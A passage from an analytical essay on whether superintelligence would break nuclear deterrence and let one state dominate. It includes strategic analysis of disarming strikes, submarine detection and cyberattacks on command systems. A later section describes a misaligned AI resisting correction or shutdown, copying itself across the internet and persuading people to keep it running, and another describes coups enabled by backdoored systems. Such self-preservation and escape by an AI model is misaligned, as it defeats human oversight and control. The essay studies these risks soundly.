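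In the extreme case, leaders would have no time at all. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which two militaries' automated systems react to each other faster than people can understand what is happening. Hotlines might be too slow to stop it. Such a war could begin without anyone fearing a shift in power. The risk depends on how much authority militaries give to machines, and that may keep growing after superintelligence arrives. The risk adds to the danger of the last years before superintelligence mainly because governments that already expect a preventive attack would be quicker to mistake a malfunction for the start of one.

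## The view that nuclear deterrence will hold

A state with superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power only if it could escape nuclear retaliation. Some specialists in nuclear strategy think that no AI, however capable, will make escape possible. If they are right, the United States and China will still be able to destroy each other's cities after one of them has superintelligence. Neither could dictate terms to the other, and the state that was behind in AI would have little reason to start a preventive war.

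James Fearon makes the case for this view in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, though his 1995 paper supplies much of the theory behind fears of great power war. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a state would have needed a great power ally. Now its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme. For the same reason, Fearon doubts that even huge economic growth from AI would let a state overrun a nuclear-armed rival.

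He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill decide the outcome, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the stakes. AI could make a state much stronger without making it care more. In the terms of Fearon's earlier model, the rising state's chance of winning anything vital to its rival would hardly change, so the rival would have no reason to attack early.

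This reasoning does not cover everything great powers fight over. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory that its opponent would not risk its own cities to defend. Better targeting might, for example, help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

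### What no AI could do

Arguments about superintelligence are hard to settle when one side can always imagine another capability. In Fearon's example, a country disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks (an "air gap") so that a rival's AI cannot break in, but the AI might then brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. Fearon has no answer to that, though he suspects that a world with working mind control would have bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He finds it more useful to ask what no AI could do, and he intends his answers to apply to everything from today's models to superintelligence.

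Physics and randomness both limit what an AI can do. No AI will invent faster-than-light travel, for example. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI cannot know the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information needed to predict the toss. Fearon extends the point to any event that depends on a vast number of small, mostly invisible interactions. He doubts that an AI could predict next week's lottery numbers or whether it will be raining in Beijing on a particular day many months ahead.

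A disarming strike belongs in this category, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right on the first attempt. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can learn from daily experience, whereas no one can rehearse a disarming strike. An AI could simulate one, but the simulation would rest on many simplifying assumptions, and the AI's owners would struggle to tell good forecasts from badly misleading ones.

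Fearon adds that human organisations are slow to deploy new weapons. Deployment takes thousands of decisions by people who have different goals and do not share everything they know, and the delay gives a rival time to respond.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises the book, results in theoretical computer science imply that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum computer, could combine data from many different sensors well enough for a disarming strike. An attacker needs this sensor fusion to find every submarine and missile launcher. The defender can make it harder by adding decoys, and AI may help design better ones. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon look for similar limits in computational complexity and physics.

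Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also expect deterrence to survive, and they discussed the evidence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. But Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist on computing. His caution seems right, because a problem can be intractable in general and still have many easy cases. Fearon's point about testing is harder to answer. An attacker could test parts of its plan, for instance by tracking a rival's submarines for years and checking its predictions whenever one returned to port. But it could never rehearse the whole attack against an enemy doing everything it could to hide.

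### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), forthcoming work by Coates concludes that this is so technically demanding that even a state with sole possession of powerful AI would probably not gain such an advantage.

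Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could be enough to overcome deterrence, but he lists demanding requirements for an attacker. It must destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo before the defender can fire on warning, and it needs missile defences to stop whatever survives. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

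Suppose the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker destroys each with the same independent probability.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9995 | 0.1 | 90% |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, which would be extraordinary for any military operation, the attack would probably fail to destroy the whole arsenal. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying it all, the attacker must fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. But if missile defences stop 95 per cent of the weapons that survive, a 99 per cent success rate against each weapon is enough for about a 90 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation.

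In reality, the weapons' chances of survival would not be independent. If the 200 weapons were on ten submarines, and the attacker had a 0.99 chance of sinking each submarine, the chance that no weapons survived would rise from 13 to 90 per cent. The expected number of surviving weapons would still be two, but a single surviving submarine would carry 20.

A single attack on the command system could prevent the whole arsenal from launching. Suppose it has probability r of doing so, and that if it fails, the attacker still has a 0.99 chance of destroying each of the 200 weapons. The chance of no retaliation is then r + 0.13(1 − r), which reaches 90 per cent when r is about 0.88. One operation that works nearly nine times in ten sounds much more achievable than 200 that almost never fail, so command systems are the most important weak point in the case for deterrence.

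But correlation can also hurt the attacker. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a flaw in its AI makes it mistake a certain kind of decoy for a launcher. Its chance of complete success cannot exceed 80 per cent, however accurate its missiles are, and if the flaw is real, many of the defender's weapons may survive.

How good the odds must be depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

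(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the loss that the attacker suffers either way. If I is small, a 13 per cent chance of success justifies a strike only for a prize worth more than six times the damage. At 90 per cent, the prize need only be worth a ninth of the damage. A ruthless government might therefore attack without being certain of success, although a ninth of the damage from a nuclear attack on its cities is still enormous. The paper argues that an AGI race lacks this restraint. Its argument assumes that the winner would dominate its rival in every domain and leave it unable to retaliate, which Fearon disputes.

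Analysts have also long disagreed about whether an attacker must destroy every weapon. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons has a 98 per cent chance of leaving five or fewer. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics would still see this as a failure, since even a few nuclear explosions in American cities would be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. On that view, an AI that could never guarantee a disarming strike might still make its owner's nuclear threats more believable. The rival would then have much less to bid with in Fearon's auction and would regain some of its motive for preventive war.

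Leaders may refuse to attack even when an attack would probably succeed. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and Winter-Levy says this was partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack. Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken this restraint. If missiles land within metres of a silo, much smaller warheads will destroy it with little fallout, and he estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But a leader would still risk losing whole cities if the plan failed, and no one would ever have tried it before.

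### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Radar works poorly underwater, so searchers rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and modern submarines hardly make. According to Winter-Levy, submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean and find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

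AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale puts most weight on satellites. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect by day or night and in any weather. The United States plans to launch the first of a constellation of radar satellites in 2028. Other satellites could use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, to find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite would detect submarines only intermittently, so an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each one. Pimpale expects AI research to make such drones much more autonomous.

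Winter-Levy doubts that the drones could do this. Most can't operate for long or communicate covertly over long distances, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. The defender could sabotage sensors in contested waters, jam their signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensor networks help protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships and underwater drones, though not of satellites.

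History gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy its whole arsenal. Winter-Levy also cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. That forecast could be wrong if AI progresses very quickly, but the argument that submarines will become vulnerable still depends on fleets of satellites and drones that no one has built.

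### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. The software would not have to locate each truck exactly, because in most public models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads. The smaller that area is, the fewer warheads the attacker needs.

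Lalwani lists cheap responses, drawing on work by Thomas MacDonald. The defender can build decoy trucks, hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster or, in a war, shoot down the satellites searching for them. None of this requires advanced AI. Moving launchers at night or under cloud has also helped in the past, but the radar satellites that Pimpale describes would remove that advantage. Those satellites would not see into a tunnel, and a good decoy might still fool them.

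Mobile missiles therefore look more vulnerable than submarines. Better software could also expose them without warning, because an attacker could analyse its existing images more effectively without building anything its rival could see. But the attacker would still have to hit every launcher within minutes and coordinate those strikes with its attacks on the silos and submarines.

### Attacking command systems

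A nuclear arsenal is useless if no one can order it to fire. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect an attack, inform leaders and pass on their orders. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon, and AI will not change that. But AI could help track command aircraft and other mobile posts, and autonomous weapons could attack command centres very quickly, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out.

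Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker probably couldn't take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but might delay or confuse it, or make its operators doubt what they see. Even a short delay could matter, because missiles fired from a submarine on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

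Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, though, and their owners will also use AI to defend them. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a defender that noticed might assume an attack was coming. The attacker would also have to test its software on a copy of a secret system that it only partly understood. Fearon recommends much stricter air gaps, and printed tables of random codes for messages that have to travel by radio.

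Disabling the command system may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. Fearon adds that a cyberattack disables a command system only for a time, so the attacker must still destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A realistic value of r in the calculation above is therefore probably well below 0.88 against any state with such arrangements. But no outsider can measure r, so the case for deterrence depends most on trust at this point.

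### Defending against missiles

A state could also escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles that survived its attack. Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but the defenders would have to train it on data about the enemy's decoys, which the enemy can hide or falsify by manipulating its missile tests.

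Optimists about missile defence expect AI to make it affordable to build enough interceptors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale makes a more modest argument that does not depend on robots. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the defence would win. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

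But in Pimpale's example the price of an interceptor falls by a factor of 100. A tenfold fall would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and cheap decoys would then give the attacker the advantage again. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would have to fall by another two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale has some evidence that this is possible. A star tracker, which works out a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military products, which require more paperwork and staff with security clearances. So missile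 defences may well become much cheaper, but he does not show that they would become cheap enough to stop a large arsenal.

A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, perhaps along the same routes as illegal drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Even with AI to detect such attempts, a government could never be sure that it had found every device.

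### Unlisted routes and fast progress

A superintelligence might find a method of attack that no one has thought of. Fearon and Winter-Levy both accept this possibility, and reviewing known threats one by one cannot rule it out. Fearon's argument from general limits is stronger, because an attacker still could not rehearse an unfamiliar method at full scale against a real enemy. But he admits that these limits are loose. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will do things we cannot imagine can reasonably assign a few per cent chance to it finding a method that works. If a state dreads subjugation enough, even a small chance of it may justify a limited attack.

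Speed is a more concrete problem. Nearly every reply to a threat in Fearon's chapter requires the defender to react, which takes time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated military research, a rival might find weaknesses in such systems much faster than anyone could redesign them, and some might be impossible to fix.

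Winter-Levy agrees that deterrence depends on whether AI progresses faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there could be temporary windows in which an attack looks possible. But the attacker would need years to build a missile shield or fill the ocean with drones, and its rival would see the work under way and could deploy netting and decoys much faster. The danger is greatest if the attacker's advantage comes entirely from software, as it might against mobile missiles and command networks, because the defender may not learn of its weakness until the attack begins. Even then, the attacker's armed forces would have to learn to use and trust a new system before the window closed, and Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI's report of where all of China's weapons were.

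### Arms races and hair triggers

Deterrence could hold despite all this and still become more dangerous. Fearon acknowledges that if AI weakens existing forces, the effort to restore them may bring arms races and new risks. Many measures that protect an arsenal also make accidents more likely. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles will crash more often if they drive faster. A government that fears for its command network may let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. Fearon suggests that missiles could receive their targets before launch and need no contact afterwards, but admits that this would be dangerous.

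A state that doubts its second-strike capability may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies this as a risk for nuclear states that fear falling behind in AI. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident in their second-strike capability to be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A government could therefore respond to a weaker arsenal by making its warning systems faster and more automatic, which would leave its leaders less time to discover a false alarm. Pimpale expects governments to start making such changes before anyone has the weapons he describes, if they come to believe those weapons are coming.

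The United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). At least two of them have also accepted some limits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Rendall and colleagues are not confident that every nuclear power will hold back in this way. Even if a government kept such a promise, its leaders could still rely on AI to determine whether an attack was under way.

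## The view that the first state to superintelligence will dominate

People who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate think that nuclear deterrence would fail, or that the leading state could find a way around it. Most of them expect a technological gap so wide that resistance would be hopeless, rather than a long war. Some hope that rivals would recognise this and accept the leading state's terms.

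### From Bostrom to the race of 2026

Two terms used to discuss this view come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Dominance by one state is therefore only one kind of singleton, and states could also create one by agreement. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough for complete world domination.

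Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised Nick Bostrom's argument for an online reading group. Leading technology projects were often only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead that short becomes decisive only if AI improves so fast that a project just behind is still far weaker when the first one reaches superintelligence. The gap would also be wider if ideas spread slowly, or if a project could stay ahead more easily once it was far enough in front.

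Bostrom mostly asked about single projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) applied the idea to the United States and China. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The two armies were similar in size, but the ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition troops and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and that a lead of months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

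The comparison shows what better technology can do on a conventional battlefield. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even after such a one-sided victory the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

Both works are early statements of the view. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the idea took shape before large language models, when many theorists imagined an AI that could rewrite its own code and become superintelligent within hours or weeks. Today's systems need long training runs, so he expects the path to superintelligence to take months or years. Several projects might then be approaching it at the same time, which makes a decisive lead less likely.

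By 2025 the idea had entered American policy, though *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's term. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance", and the president has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wrote in the *Financial Times* that American cyber security depends on "maximizing the US lead over China in AI" (quoted in the NonZero Newsletter). *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, goes further and calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, surpassing even nuclear weapons.

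Analysts have been more cautious. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) of the RAND Corporation told a Senate subcommittee that a decisive weapon was one of five things to plan for. His testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

### How to judge a route to dominance

Pimpale makes Bostrom's definition easier to apply. In his version, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. The second condition excludes weapons that a government would never use. No democracy would release a plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity, for example, though a terrorist group might.

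He then asks how plausible each route is, how close the technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs and how others could counter it. He also asks how long an actor would have to control a superintelligence before the plan worked. A government could wait years, but a rogue employee might have only a few hours.

Against a nuclear power, a route must also prevent retaliation or make it bearable.

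Pimpale expects the first workable route to use technology that people can already imagine. Early superintelligence would probably reach the nearest inventions first, and a state with rivals close behind would not wait for a better option. He cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. One successful prediction is weak evidence, since novelists have also imagined many weapons that nobody built. If Pimpale is right, though, rivals can start preparing for such technology now.

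### New weapons

Mitre and Predd use the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's examples include millions of mouse-sized drones that could slip into a rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces.

The leader needs much more than a good weapon design to use this route. Pimpale reports the criticism that a new weapon may require large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments. The armed forces then have to fit the weapon into their existing plans and equipment.

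A rival that was behind in AI could use this time to steal the design, disperse its forces, develop a countermeasure or even field the weapon first. Mitre told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. A state that reached superintelligence a few months after its rival could still end up stronger if its factories and armed forces adapted faster.

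In comments on Grace's summary, readers debated whether the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru were an example of a decisive advantage. In each, a few hundred men with better technology overthrew an empire of millions. But the Spaniards also took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and recruited many of the empires' discontented subjects. The conquests are therefore poor evidence that technology alone is enough for a decisive advantage. They also suggest that a state with superintelligence might do more damage by turning its rivals' allies and citizens against them than by inventing a single weapon.

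### Disabling a rival with cyberattacks

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would find and exploit so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could replace a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people.

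Cyberattack is the route to dominance that needs the fewest materials. Pimpale notes that a cyberweapon requires only a computer, whereas a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. The leading state could therefore attack soon after its AI became capable enough, and foreign satellites would have little to detect. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down older militaries by hacking alone, before anyone had widely deployed superintelligence.

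However, preventing a retaliatory cyberattack is much easier than preventing all retaliation. Unless the strike also disabled the nuclear command system, the victim could respond with missiles. It could also keep clean copies of its software, and the leader's advantage would fade as the victim repaired its systems.

### Outproducing the rest of the world

Aschenbrenner also expects AI to automate physical work. He thinks robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would be far larger than those of its rivals. The leader could then build billions of drones.

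The leader needs capable robots, vast supplies of energy and raw materials, and several years of peace to do this. Its rivals would see the factories going up. They could build their own, buy or steal the technology, or attack before the gap became too wide.

An industrial race might also suit China better than the United States. Aschenbrenner himself notes that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories become much more secure. If China does steal them, the United States could reach superintelligence first and still fall behind in production.

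Another objection is that the other states would join forces. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes this objection, which it describes as the belief that growth will be continuous, that trade and theft will spread that growth among many projects, and that coalitions will offset the front-runner's lead. In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. A superpower would need far less, since a state with a quarter of world output would match all the others combined if it tripled its production while theirs stayed the same.

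Even an economy that large would not by itself protect the leader's cities from nuclear missiles, so this route also depends on what the factories could build.

### Coercion without war

A leader might not have to fight if its rivals believed it would win. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after others learn about them, from covert ones, which work only while they remain secret. A state can threaten its rivals openly with a fleet of drones or a missile shield. But if it threatened to exploit a hidden flaw in their software, they would search for the flaw and fix it. A leader whose whole advantage was in software might therefore have to choose between attacking and losing its advantage.

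Aschenbrenner's plan relies on coercion backed by rewards. He wants an alliance of democracies to reach superintelligence well ahead of its rivals and use the lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with military power. That regime restrained countries without nuclear weapons but did not disarm the Soviet Union or China, so it is a weak precedent for imposing terms on a nuclear-armed great power.

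Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could do two difficult things: reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Chinese leaders could refuse those rules as long as they trusted their nuclear deterrent.

### Peace after a dangerous passage

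If one state did become dominant, Organski's power transition theory would predict peace, because no challenger would be strong enough to fight it. Bostrom likewise lists an end to dangerous arms races among the advantages of a singleton.

In Powell's model, preponderance can bring peace, but only after the weaker side has accepted a much worse deal. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 95 per cent while it still has only half of what the two sides are competing for. It would then prefer war to the status quo unless its losses from fighting would exceed 45 per cent of the total.

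The danger of war comes before one state dominates, while the weaker side can still resist, so the NonZero Newsletter objects to McGuire's plan to maximise the American lead. It estimates that lead at about seven months and argues that if the lead held or grew as AI came closer to conferring total dominance, China would have more and more reason to strike first. A close race is also risky. Aschenbrenner thinks two rivals going through an intelligence explosion together would keep producing weapons that upset deterrence, so the world might have to survive several dangerous transitions.

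The belief that the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate could make the transition to superintelligence dangerous even if the belief is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government in scenarios set after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the same expectation could drive an all-out race. They would rather make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that the country would have less to fear from one.

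Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States, many of them in the technology industry, created most of the story of a race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed the sale of some advanced chips to China. But if Chinese leaders come to believe the story, they may feel they have to start racing.

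### Why a leader might hold back

A state could gain a decisive advantage and choose not to use it. While the United States had its early nuclear lead, some senior officers argued for preventive war, but President Eisenhower rejected this because it would kill so many people. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said. Pimpale includes political will in his definition because of constraints like this.

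American leaders may also have doubted they would win. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A few atomic bombs might not have defeated it, and it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

Fear of failure would be a strong reason to hold back. In the earlier example, an even share of the benefits was worth 5 and the whole was worth 10. A leader that expected to lose everything if its bid for dominance failed would need more than a 50 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt. It would need better odds if it cared less about gaining the second half than about keeping the first. If the value of the benefits rose with the square root of its share, for example, it would need a chance of about 71 per cent.

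Bostrom thought that for reasons of this kind a group of people would be less likely than a superintelligent machine to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. But a leader is also under pressure to act quickly, because it may lose its chance as competitors catch up. A government that meant only to protect itself might also decide that halting everyone else's AI was the safest way to do so. Rivals therefore have little reason to rely on a leader's promise to hold back, even if the promise is sincere.

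### Losing control of the winning system

The argument so far assumes that the winning state would control its superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* identifies this assumption as the main difference between people who expect one state to dominate and people who expect AI to drive humanity to extinction. The two groups largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be and how soon it might arrive.

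Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as the greatest danger of a race. Developers can reward an AI for behaving well in training, but they do not know why it behaves that way, because many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. A system with the wrong goals might act very differently once it was in use. It could harm people without hating them, for example by taking resources that they need. More power would help it achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would get in the way, so it would have reason to resist correction. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

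A race to superintelligence would make losing control of the system harder to prevent. Governments would have less time for safety research, keep more of their work secret and find it harder to cooperate with rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If they did lose control, the system itself would dominate, and the reasons for expecting a human government to hold back would no longer apply.

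Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a state with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its AI safe and still be ahead, whereas a state with a two-month lead could not. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a large lead to a small one, but the leader would have to know how far ahead it was, and AI progress is hard for outsiders to measure. A government unsure whether it led by two years or two months would probably be reluctant to stop. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the current American administration would use its lead for safety, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

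The size of the risk is very uncertain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

But even a moderate risk weakens the case for seeking dominance. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of overcoming its rivals and a separate 75 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI. Its chance of doing both is about 68 per cent, less than the 71 per cent that the cautious leader in the example above would need.

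### Dominance at home

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for wanting the democracies to win is that he fears what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Robot soldiers and police would obey every order, and AI could monitor each citizen for signs of dissent. Coups and popular revolts, which have ended many dictatorships, might become impossible.

A democracy that won the race would face a similar danger. *The three main doctrines* describes "snap coups", in which the people who control a superintelligence use it to take over their own government. An engineer could do this by hiding a backdoor in the system, or a hacker by inserting one from outside. Even without a coup, a small group with that much power could ignore courts, elections and legislatures. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence might produce a dictator at home.

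Defenders of a democratic lead can reply that someone will probably build superintelligence, and that a country with a free press and independent courts is more likely to restrain whoever owns it. Bostrom also thought that a singleton could be democratic and contain many different societies. The reply is a persuasive argument for preferring a democracy to a dictatorship, but a weaker one for dominance, because the checks on a democracy's leaders depend partly on no single person controlling its armed forces, and automated armies could make such control possible.

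Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Bostrom notes that when a country adopts ruinous policies today, its people can emigrate, other countries can offer a better example, and stronger rivals may overtake it. None of this would help under a bad singleton, which might last indefinitely. He also says that a singleton created beforehand, on fairer terms, could prevent a single state from seizing a decisive technological lead.

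### One estimate of the odds

A forecaster writing on an online forum gives a 17 per cent chance that one state will dominate, a 25 per cent chance that power will remain divided, and a 58 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future.

The estimate starts with a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to dominate and a one-third chance that it will seek to divide power. An attempt at dominance has a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, because the project's leaders would cut corners on safety and might misuse their power. Seeking to divide power has a three in four chance of avoiding it. Multiplying these figures gives a 1/6 chance of dominance and a 1/4 chance of divided power, which leaves a 7/12 chance of catastrophe.

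All four inputs are one person's judgement, unsupported by data or a model. The calculation counts every attempt at dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success, although the forecaster describes a case in which rivals catch a secret project and force it to share. The results are also sensitive to the inputs. If half of the attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe instead of a quarter, the chance of dominance would double to 33 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 42 per cent. The forecaster's original figures put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if the leading project seeks dominance and 25 per cent if it seeks a divided outcome.

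## The view that threats of sabotage can preserve a balance

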